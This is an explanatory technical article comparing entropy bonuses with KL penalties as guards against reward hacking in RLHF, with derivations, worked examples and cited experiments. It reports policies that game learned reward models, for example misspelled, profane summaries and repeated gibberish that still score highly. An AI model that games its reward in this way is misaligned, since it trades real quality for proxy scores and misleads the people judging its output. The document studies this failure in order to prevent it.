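# Does entropy regularisation prevent reward hacking in online RLHF, compared with a KL penalty?

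## What is reward hacking in RLHF, and what are the two regularisers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF suits qualities such as helpfulness or good style, which people recognise easily but struggle to write down as rules.

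The weak point of RLHF is the reward model, which only approximates what people want. A language model trained against it for too long starts to produce answers that score highly but read badly. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from the one training started from. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, is a proposed substitute. It takes less memory and computation because it doesn't need a copy of the starting model during training.

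### The training pipeline

Lambert (2026) divides RLHF into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used these steps in an early OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, to train models to summarise Reddit posts whose writers had included a short summary.

The team first trained a pretrained language model to imitate the human-written summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is the starting point for reinforcement learning, and a frozen copy of it is the reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

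Next comes the reward model. Hired labellers saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one, and the project gathered 64,832 such comparisons. The judgements were noisy. On a subset of the pairs the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. To turn choices into scores, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests that gives each competitor a hidden strength. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, its strength is $e^{r(x,y)}$. The chance that a judge prefers it to a rival response $y'$ is its share of their combined strength, which simplifies to

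$$\Pr(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. The reward model is itself a language model, with an added output layer that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the recorded comparisons, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Only differences matter in this formula, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by giving the human-written summaries an average score of 0.

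In the third step, the language model, now called the policy and written $\pi$, writes summaries of new posts. The reward model scores each summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Training is "online" because the scores always apply to fresh text from the current policy. Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only with supervised learning.

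### What overoptimisation looks like

The same project also deliberately over-optimised some policies. The team trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to judge the output. One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, which the human-written summary stated in one plain sentence. A heavily optimised policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a profane plea for a change of policy. Its summaries of unrelated posts, one about a workmate who watched Netflix all day and another about old scars, repeated the misspellings and much of the ending.

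Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post. But the reward model rated this sort of text far higher than labellers did, and with enough optimisation its scores became anti-correlated with human preference. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the quality that score stands for. Overoptimisation is the regime in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

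The reward model's scores diverge from human preferences because the model has limited capacity and was trained on comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Even within that range, the project's main reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy can therefore gain reward by padding its summaries. Outside that range, no data constrain the scores. Lambert regards overoptimisation as unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned approximation and a strong optimiser will exploit its errors.

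### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Both regularisers are averages of log-probabilities. To compare them, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a plain summary A and an odd summary B. The reference policy assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B.

The entropy of the policy is the average of $-\log \pi$ over the policy's own responses:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

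It is zero when the policy always gives the same response, and greatest when all responses are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ averages over the same responses but uses the reference policy's log-probabilities, so it is high when the policy often writes things that the reference policy would rarely write. The KL divergence is the difference between them:

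$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi).$$

A policy that writes A and B equally often has an entropy of $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats. Its cross-entropy is $-0.5\log 0.9 - 0.5\log 0.1 = 1.204$ nats, so its KL divergence is the difference, 0.511 nats. Four policies compare as follows.

| Probability of A, B | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
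|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 (same as reference) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.325 | 2.083 | 1.758 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

A policy that mostly writes the plain summary has the same entropy as one that mostly writes the odd summary, because entropy depends only on how widely the probability is spread, not on which text receives it. The KL divergence is 0 nats for the first policy and 1.758 nats for the second. But it is also small for the policy in the last row, which has lost all variety by always giving the response that the reference policy already favoured.

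That asymmetry comes from averaging over the policy's own responses, which textbooks call the reverse KL divergence. Lambert explains that it heavily penalises the policy for putting a lot of probability on responses to which the reference policy gives little.

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates both regularisers by sampling responses from the policy, adding up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens, and averaging across responses. For the KL divergence, it must also run each response through the frozen reference policy, an extra pass that an entropy bonus avoids.

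### The two objectives

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and with an entropy bonus it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,H(\pi),$$

in both cases averaged over prompts. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are exchange rates: they set how many points of proxy reward one nat is worth. Reinforcement learning with the second kind of objective goes by the name of maximum entropy RL.

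Substituting the definition of KL divergence into the first objective shows how close the two are:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ combines an entropy bonus of the same strength with a bonus for writing text that has high probability under the reference policy. Replacing the penalty with a pure entropy bonus removes only the second part, so the case for the replacement depends on that part being unnecessary.

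The two regularisers are easy to confuse because KL divergence is also called relative entropy, and many papers therefore call a KL penalty "entropy regularisation". A result about "entropy-regularised" RLHF may thus concern the usual penalty, with a reference policy in place. Checking the formula for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, or some other fixed prior, is the safe way to tell. A second ambiguity is that some algorithms limit the KL divergence between the policy and its own previous version, which restricts the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting policy.

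### Where the term sits: reward or loss

Code can apply either regulariser in two places, and the difference is easiest to see in the algorithms.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, was the standard choice in early RLHF. It samples a batch of text and then takes several small training steps on it. For each token it tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the token's probability now and its probability when the batch was sampled. It also estimates an advantage $A$, which says how much better the token turned out than expected, using an extra network (the critic) that predicts future reward. The objective for each token is

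$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a good token has become 20% more probable than it was at sampling time, a further increase does not improve the objective. Clipping therefore removes the incentive for a large step, but the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that it does not cap the ratio or the KL divergence. It also does not keep the policy near its starting point, because the comparison restarts with every batch and many small steps can add up to a large change. Lambert adds that developers often take only one step per batch with language models. The ratio is then exactly 1, so clipping never acts and the KL penalty has to restrain the policy.

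The classic entropy bonus is a separate term in this algorithm's loss. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) gives the usual form as the clipped objective, minus $c_1$ times the critic's error, plus $c_2$ times the entropy of the policy's action distribution at the current step. For a language model, this is the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position in the sampled text.

The alternative is reward shaping, which changes the score of each response before the algorithm sees it. The shaped reward is

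$$r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log\pi(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

for the KL penalty and $r(x,y) - \alpha\log\pi(y \mid x)$ for the entropy bonus. Averaged over the policy's responses, these give back the two objectives above. The placements do not train identically, though. A term in the loss widens the next-token distribution at positions that the policy happened to reach. A term in the reward counts towards the whole response, so an early word also earns credit for leading to passages with many possible continuations.

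RLHF code traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm often used to train reasoning models, adds the penalty to the loss instead.

A simpler algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), drops the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline. The response's advantage is its reward minus that baseline. If four responses earn 2, 0, 1 and 1, the first has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of 4/3, so training makes it more likely. The second has an advantage of −4/3, and the last two have advantages of zero. Leaving each response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) brought the method to RLHF, treating the whole response as a single action. It reports that even plain REINFORCE,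 the algorithm RLOO builds on, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of comparisons that a model's response wins.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) reports the most direct test of replacing the KL penalty with entropy regularisation, using RLOO with reward shaping. Both regularisers are applied through the reward and all runs use the same optimiser, so the comparison mostly isolates the choice of regulariser. The remaining difference is that Çağatan and Akgün divide the entropy term by response length. Every extra token lowers $\log\pi$, so a policy could otherwise raise its entropy bonus just by writing more.

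### Where the two terms came from

Adding an entropy bonus is the older practice, and it came from control problems and games. *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) gives the standard reason for it, which is that a larger coefficient makes play more random and so increases exploration. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024), a tutorial for robotics and biology, describes the aim as succeeding at the task while acting as randomly as possible. In both fields, the bonus was meant to keep a system from settling early on a mediocre routine, not to protect against a faulty reward.

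Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) brought KL control to dialogue models in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They wanted to improve chatbots using a fixed set of past conversations, without trying new replies during training. A learner trained this way tends to overrate replies that the data hardly cover, because it picks the maximum of many noisy estimates. To counter this, they penalised divergence from a pretrained model.

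They also split the penalty in two, as above. The log-probability under the pretrained model steers towards realistic replies. They called the $-\log\pi$ part "analogous to entropy regularization" and valued it because dialogue systems are prone to collapse into a few dull, repeated answers. They then restated the whole objective, which still includes the pretrained model, as an "entropy-regularized Q-function". The term "entropy regularization" has therefore been ambiguous for as long as the method has been used in dialogue.

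OpenAI's early work adopted both the penalty and this interpretation of it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote that the KL term "plays the role of an entropy bonus". They also used it to keep the policy where the reward model is valid and, in tasks about style, to keep the text coherent and on topic. In some experiments, they adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per update to hold the KL divergence at a target value. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their own KL term acts as an entropy bonus, encouraging exploration and deterring collapse onto one kind of output, and also stops the policy from producing text too unlike what the reward model saw in training.

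According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers have since mostly gone back to a small fixed $\beta$, and many recipes for reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer, leave out the KL term. The KL penalty is still the norm with learned reward models, and Lambert calls it the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026.

Ziegler and colleagues report an early test of keeping only the entropy half of the KL penalty in a single appendix table. The task was to continue a passage of fiction in a positive tone, and the proxy reward came from a classifier of Amazon reviews. With no regulariser, the policy answered different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They then added an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats. Over continuations of 24 tokens, that is 1.25 nats per token, roughly a free choice among three or four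 tokens at every step. The output became more varied but was still gibberish, a reshuffling of "instantly", "surprisingly" and "Love this ride". Both policies scored about +8.0, which corresponds to 99.97% positive on the classifier. The evidence is limited to a few samples from one small task, with no human ratings.

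## Which responses does each term favour once training has converged?

The exact solution to each objective is a formula for the policy that training would reach if it ran long enough with a flexible enough model. The two formulas show which responses each regulariser favours, but not how training reaches that policy.

### The best policy under each objective

The standard derivation for the KL penalty comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced a way to train on recorded comparisons without reinforcement learning. Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The objective is

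$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Because $r(y) = \beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, fixes that. Call the result $\pi^*$. The objective becomes

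$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so the only way to raise $J$ is to shrink the KL divergence from $\pi^*$. By Gibbs' inequality, that divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

For the entropy bonus, Çağatan and Akgün follow the same steps with no $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and obtain

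$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}, \qquad Z = \sum_y e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

This second sum runs over every string the model could produce, so it is finite only because generation has a length limit.

In both formulas, proxy reward multiplies a starting weight. This weight is the response's probability under the reference policy for the KL penalty, and 1 for every string for the entropy bonus. The entropy bonus therefore gives a fluent summary and a random sequence of tokens the same starting weight.

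The odds between two responses make the contrast easier to see, because $Z$ cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the KL version:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

With an entropy bonus, only the last term remains, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. So if two responses have the same proxy reward, the KL penalty keeps their odds the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$, while the entropy bonus makes them equally likely. This is an advantage of the entropy bonus when several answers are equally good and the reference policy gives low probability to some of them.

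When the rewards differ, a small coefficient on either term makes the policy strongly favour the higher-reward response. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at $\beta = 0.001$, a reward 0.1 points higher makes a response more than $10^{43}$ times likelier than a rival with the same reference probability. They note that an entropy bonus alone has the same problem. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give an example based on raters' preferences. If 80% of raters prefer one response to another, and the reference policy gives both the same probability, a policy trained to convergence at $\beta = 0.1$ produces the preferred one 99.9999% of the time.

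As the KL coefficient $\beta$ grows, the policy returns to the reference policy, and as the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ grows, it approaches random text. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest proxy reward among responses that the reference policy can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it concentrates on the highest proxy reward among all strings. These last two limits are nearly the same in practice, because a language model gives almost every string a nonzero probability.

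In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the KL formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the trained policy as the posterior. They argue that the penalty is needed even with a perfect reward, because maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring string. An entropy bonus would also prevent that collapse, but in their terms it starts from a prior that makes every string equally likely.

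### An entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards random text

That uniform prior can be written out explicitly. If there are $N$ possible strings, the uniform distribution $U$ gives each a probability of $1/N$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,U) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\big(N\pi(y)\big) = \log N - H(\pi).$$

Adding $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the reward is therefore the same as subtracting $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,U)$, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. This equivalence is well known in reinforcement learning. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) starts from a KL penalty and suggests using a uniform reference policy to get the ordinary entropy bonus.

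Whether it makes sense to stay close to a uniform distribution depends on the task. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, worked on simulated bodies and mazes, and even there they thought the choice was hard to justify when there are many possible actions. Language has far more. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, put a language model's vocabulary at about 150,000 tokens, compared with about ten actions in an Atari game. A vocabulary of that size allows about $10^{274}$ strings of 53 tokens, the maximum response length in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, and nearly all of those strings are nonsense.

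The KL penalty avoids this through its other half, the cross-entropy term. Folding that term into the reward leaves an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$ on a corrected reward:

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a cross-entropy term, which lowers a response's reward more the less probable that response is under the reference policy. Slocum and colleagues give the two terms separate weights.

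### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt has three kinds of response, and that responses of the same kind share their reference probability equally.

| Kind | Number of responses | Total reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Hack | 10 | 0.000001 | 4 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 1,000,000 | 0.099999 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model ranks good responses above nonsense, but it scores the hacks too highly. Training starts from the reference policy, which produces a good response 90% of the time and has an average true reward of 1.8.

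With an entropy bonus, the weight of each kind of response is the number of responses of that kind multiplied by $e^{r/\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1$, the good responses weigh $10e^2 \approx 74$, the hacks $10e^4 \approx 546$ and the nonsense 1,000,000. Nonsense gets 99.94% of the probability because there are so many nonsense responses. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.2 makes reward count for more, which favours the hacks most because they have the highest reward. They then weigh about 4.9 billion, against 220,000 for the good responses, and get 99.97% of the probability.

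With a KL penalty, each group's weight is its total reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, the weights are 6.65 for the good responses, 0.00005 for the hacks and 0.1 for the nonsense. The table shows the resulting shares when both regularisers use the same coefficient.

| $\alpha$ or $\beta$ | Entropy: good | Entropy: hacks | Entropy: nonsense | KL: good | KL: hacks | KL: nonsense |
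|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | 0.05% | 99.94% | 98.5% | 0.0008% | 1.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.16% | 47.8% | 52.0% | 99.93% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 0.005% | 99.97% | 0.02% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.0005% |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | over 99.99% | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 99.8% | under 0.001% |

With entropy regularisation, no value of $\alpha$ makes good responses more likely than hacks. There are equally many of each, so the odds of a good response against a hack are $e^{-2/\alpha}$, which is always below 1. The share of good responses peaks at about 0.16%, near $\alpha = 0.35$, where the policy shifts from mostly nonsense to mostly hacks as $\alpha$ falls. The same coefficient is close to ideal for the KL penalty.

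The corrected reward explains the difference. Each good response has a reference probability of 0.09 (natural log −2.4), and each hack has one of one in ten million (natural log −16.1). At $\beta = 0.2$, the correction lowers a good response from 2 points to 1.52 and a hack from 4 points to 0.78, so the good response now scores higher. The two score equally at $\beta \approx 0.146$, where $\beta$ times the 13.7-nat gap in log probability equals the hack's two-point lead in uncorrected reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a hack leads by 2.39 to 1.76, and hacks receive 99.8% of the probability.

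GX-Chen and colleagues tested this crossover formula in a small simulation with two high-reward groups of responses. The groups were worth 0.75 and 1.0 points, with reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicted that the policy's preference would switch from one group to the other at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the trained policy did switch between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

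The KL penalty's protection depends on both $\beta$ and the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote hacks 10% of the time and good responses 90%, the crossover would rise to $\beta \approx 0.91$, and a coefficient of 0.2 would no longer protect against them.

### How far the result depends on the numbers

Assuming equal numbers of good responses and hacks may understate the benefit of the entropy bonus, since there could be many good ways to answer and only a few ways to fool the reward model. Suppose instead that there are $G$ good responses, $K$ hacks and $M$ nonsense strings, with $G > K$ and the same scores as before. The good responses get more total probability than the hacks if $\alpha > 2/\log(G/K)$, and more than the nonsense if $\alpha < 2/\log(M/G)$. Both conditions can hold only if $G^2 > KM$.

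That condition is hard to meet with 53-token responses and a vocabulary of 150,000. Even with a single hack, good answers would need about 390 acceptable tokens at every position, far more than ordinary prose allows. The condition would be easier to meet if the reward model scored nonsense much further below good text. The entropy bonus therefore relies on the reward model to give low scores to strings unlike anything in its training data, where its scores are least reliable.

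A result by Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, makes the role of these counts more general. Once training has converged, the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

$$\alpha\log\frac{\text{number of possible responses}}{\text{number of best responses}}.$$

The bound follows from comparing the converged policy with one that chooses evenly among the best responses. The converged policy can lose reward only if it gains at least as much in entropy bonus, and the ratio of possible responses to best responses limits how much entropy it can gain. Shen also ran a simulated task with 100,000 possible actions. The entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

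The nonsense outcome also occurs in real training. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.005. By step 40, the model's first-token probabilities were nearly uniform across the vocabulary, and its answers had become largely meaningless. A coefficient of 0.001 did not cause this.

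The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on response length. Huang and colleagues point out that if the bonus shifts a probability $\varepsilon$ onto invalid tokens at each step, a response of $T$ tokens stays coherent with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 95% for a 53-token summary but under 2% for 4,096 tokens of reasoning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Mild bonuses raised accuracy when the length limit was short, but at 4,096 tokens and above every coefficient lowered it in mathematics. On Countdown, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from the unregularised policy's 64.12% to almost zero.

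These experiments used programs to check the answers, so they are evidence about nonsense but not about hacks. Their coefficients are also hard to compare with $\alpha$ in the formula, because the bonus applies to individual tokens. Çağatan and Akgün divide the entropy term by response length, so their coefficients are also hard to compare directly with $\alpha$. If every response has 53 tokens, their coefficients of 0.01 to 0.5 correspond to $\alpha$ between about 0.0002 and 0.009. With a vocabulary of 150,000, completely random text would then earn a bonus of between 0.1 and 6 points. At the lower end, random text earns too little to make up for even a small loss of proxy reward, so hacks are the likely outcome under the formula.

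### What the formulas leave out

Real training runs seldom reach the optimum that the formulas describe. Practical algorithms optimise only approximations of these objectives, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. Training also starts from the reference policy, with or without a KL penalty. So in the example, an entropy-regularised run begins with 90% good responses, and it may still produce mostly good responses if it stops early enough.

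Rare hacks also take time to find. Çağatan and Akgün's runs sample 64 responses per batch and last about one pass through the data. If one response in a million is a hack, an unchanged policy would take about 15,600 batches on average to produce one. The same delay applies to a KL-regularised run. This estimate is too high, though, because it treats responses as unrelated. In a neural network, rewarding a slightly exaggerated summary also raises the probability of more exaggerated ones, so a policy can drift towards a hack in small steps.

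A run can also end with a policy that scores below the optimum of its objective. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a correct answer was worth 1 point, while the entropy bonus for perfectly random tokens could not exceed about $0.005 \times \log 150{,}000 \approx 0.06$ points. The policy that wrote nonsense therefore scored worse on its own objective than the policy it started from. This probably happened because, once every sampled answer to a question is wrong, all the answers have the same reward and an advantage of zero, so only the entropy term changes the policy.

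Runs with the same theoretical optimum can also differ. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. Applying the KL formula $k$ times with coefficient $\beta$ gives the same policy as applying it once with $\beta/k$. In the worked example, two full rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ would end with 99.8% hacks, just like one round at $\beta = 0.1$. In the paper's experiments, the two procedures achieved equivalent proxy rewards, but the runs with resets had a significantly higher true reward. The closed-form solution cannot account for that difference, which the paper explains through the dynamics of training.

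## Why would an entropy bonus be expected to guard against a wrong reward?

The worked example compared the two regularisers under one error, a reward model that overrates hacks by four points. Several theorems show more generally which reward errors a regularised policy can withstand. They are the best theoretical argument for using an entropy bonus in RLHF.

The theorems model reward error as an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and then changes the rewards, within limits, to lower the policy's return. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a guarantee against such an adversary for maximum entropy RL and suggest that it may be useful when the reward is learned or misspecified. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, cover a wider class of regularisers. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues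 (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, unify these results and derive exactly which reward changes the adversary may make. They name learning from human preferences as a setting where the guarantee matters.

### The adversary's limits

Let $\Delta r(y)$ be the amount by which the proxy overrates response $y$, so that the true reward is $r(y) - \Delta r(y)$. A negative value means that the proxy underrates the response. Choose a base distribution $\pi_0$ and a weight $\alpha$. The adversary may pick any errors that satisfy

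$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\Delta r(y)/\alpha} \le 1.$$

If the adversary changes nothing, the sum is exactly 1. Lowering the reward of one response pushes the sum above 1, so the adversary has to raise other rewards to compensate. The amount added to the sum grows exponentially with the size of the reduction, and is larger for responses with a high base probability. Husain and colleagues describe a penalty on the adversary instead of a fixed limit, but the penalty grows exponentially in the same way.

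The papers prove their results for tasks with many steps. If a whole response counts as a single action, Gibbs' inequality is enough. Call the sum $S$, for any errors at all, and define the distribution $q(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{\Delta r(y)/\alpha}/S$. The KL divergence from any policy $\pi$ to $q$ cannot be negative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta r] + \log S \ge 0.$$

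Rearranging gives a limit on how much the proxy overrates the policy on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta r] \le \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \alpha\log S.$$

When the adversary keeps to the rule, $S$ is at most 1 and the last term cannot be positive. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta r] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The left side is the true reward and the right side is the regularised objective, so the regularised objective is a lower bound on the true reward. The adversary can reduce the true reward to this bound by choosing $\Delta r = \alpha\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, which makes $S = 1$ and $q = \pi$. A policy that maximises the regularised objective therefore also maximises its true reward in the worst permitted case.

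This is an example of convex duality, which rewrites a convex function as the maximum of many linear ones. Here the convex function is the KL divergence, and each possible set of errors defines one linear function of the policy.

If $\pi_0 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the guarantee applies to the KL penalty, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. If $\pi_0$ is the uniform distribution over all $N$ responses, the guarantee applies to the entropy bonus, and the lower bound is the entropy-regularised objective minus $\alpha\log N$.

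### Why the constant matters

Subtracting $\alpha\log N$ doesn't affect training, but it changes what the theorem guarantees. Eysenbach and Levine leave this constant out. One of their examples has two options, with rewards of 2 and 1, and $\alpha = 1$. The best value of reward plus entropy is $\log(e^2 + e) = 2.31$, which is higher than either reward, so an adversary whose worst attack leaves the policy with a reward of 2.31 must have raised the rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that this always happens with a finite set of actions, so without the constant the policy is robust only to rewards that turn out better than expected.

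Subtracting $\log 2$ lowers the value to 1.62. The adversary now lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, which is a real test. The correction also resolves a puzzle that Eysenbach and Levine report in an appendix, where a larger entropy coefficient seemed to protect against fewer reward functions. With the constant included, a larger coefficient protects against more.

After the adversary's best attack on the optimal policy, both options are worth 1.62. Brekelmans and colleagues call this equality the indifference condition. It weakens a result from Husain and colleagues, who prove that a regularised policy is also optimal for the adversary's worst-case reward. If every response is equally good under that reward, then every policy is optimal for it, so in the single-step case this result matters less than the minimum reward the policy guarantees.

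Eysenbach and Levine also tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks, comparing soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum entropy algorithm, with a method that has no entropy bonus. Both earned a high ordinary reward, but only SAC earned a high worst-case reward. The worst-case reward was $r - \log\pi$, which averages to reward plus entropy, the quantity SAC is designed to maximise. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra, but it doesn't test whether a real reward model's mistakes stay within the adversary's limits.

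### The guarantee in the worked example

In the worked example, $\Delta r$ is 4 for the ten hacks and 0 for everything else. Strictly, this breaks the adversary's rule for both base distributions, because no reward rises to compensate. But the inequality still holds if we lower the floor by $\alpha\log S$. The table gives the result for each regulariser at two weights. For comparison, the reference policy has an average true reward of 1.8.

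| Regulariser and weight | Sum $S$ | Floor before correction | Floor after correction | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, 1 | 1.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.00006 | 0.00015 |
| KL, 1 | 1.00005 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.97 |
| Entropy, 0.2 | about 4,850 | 1.70 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
| KL, 0.2 | about 486 | 1.98 | 0.75 | 1.95 |

At a weight of 1, the correction is negligible and both guarantees hold, but the entropy-regularised policy is useless because it writes almost nothing but nonsense. Its floor is almost zero and its true reward is hardly any higher, so the adversary can't do much damage. Eysenbach and Levine make a similar point about robustness in general: "to be robust to everything, an optimal policy must do nothing." For a language model, the closest equivalent to doing nothing is writing near-random text.

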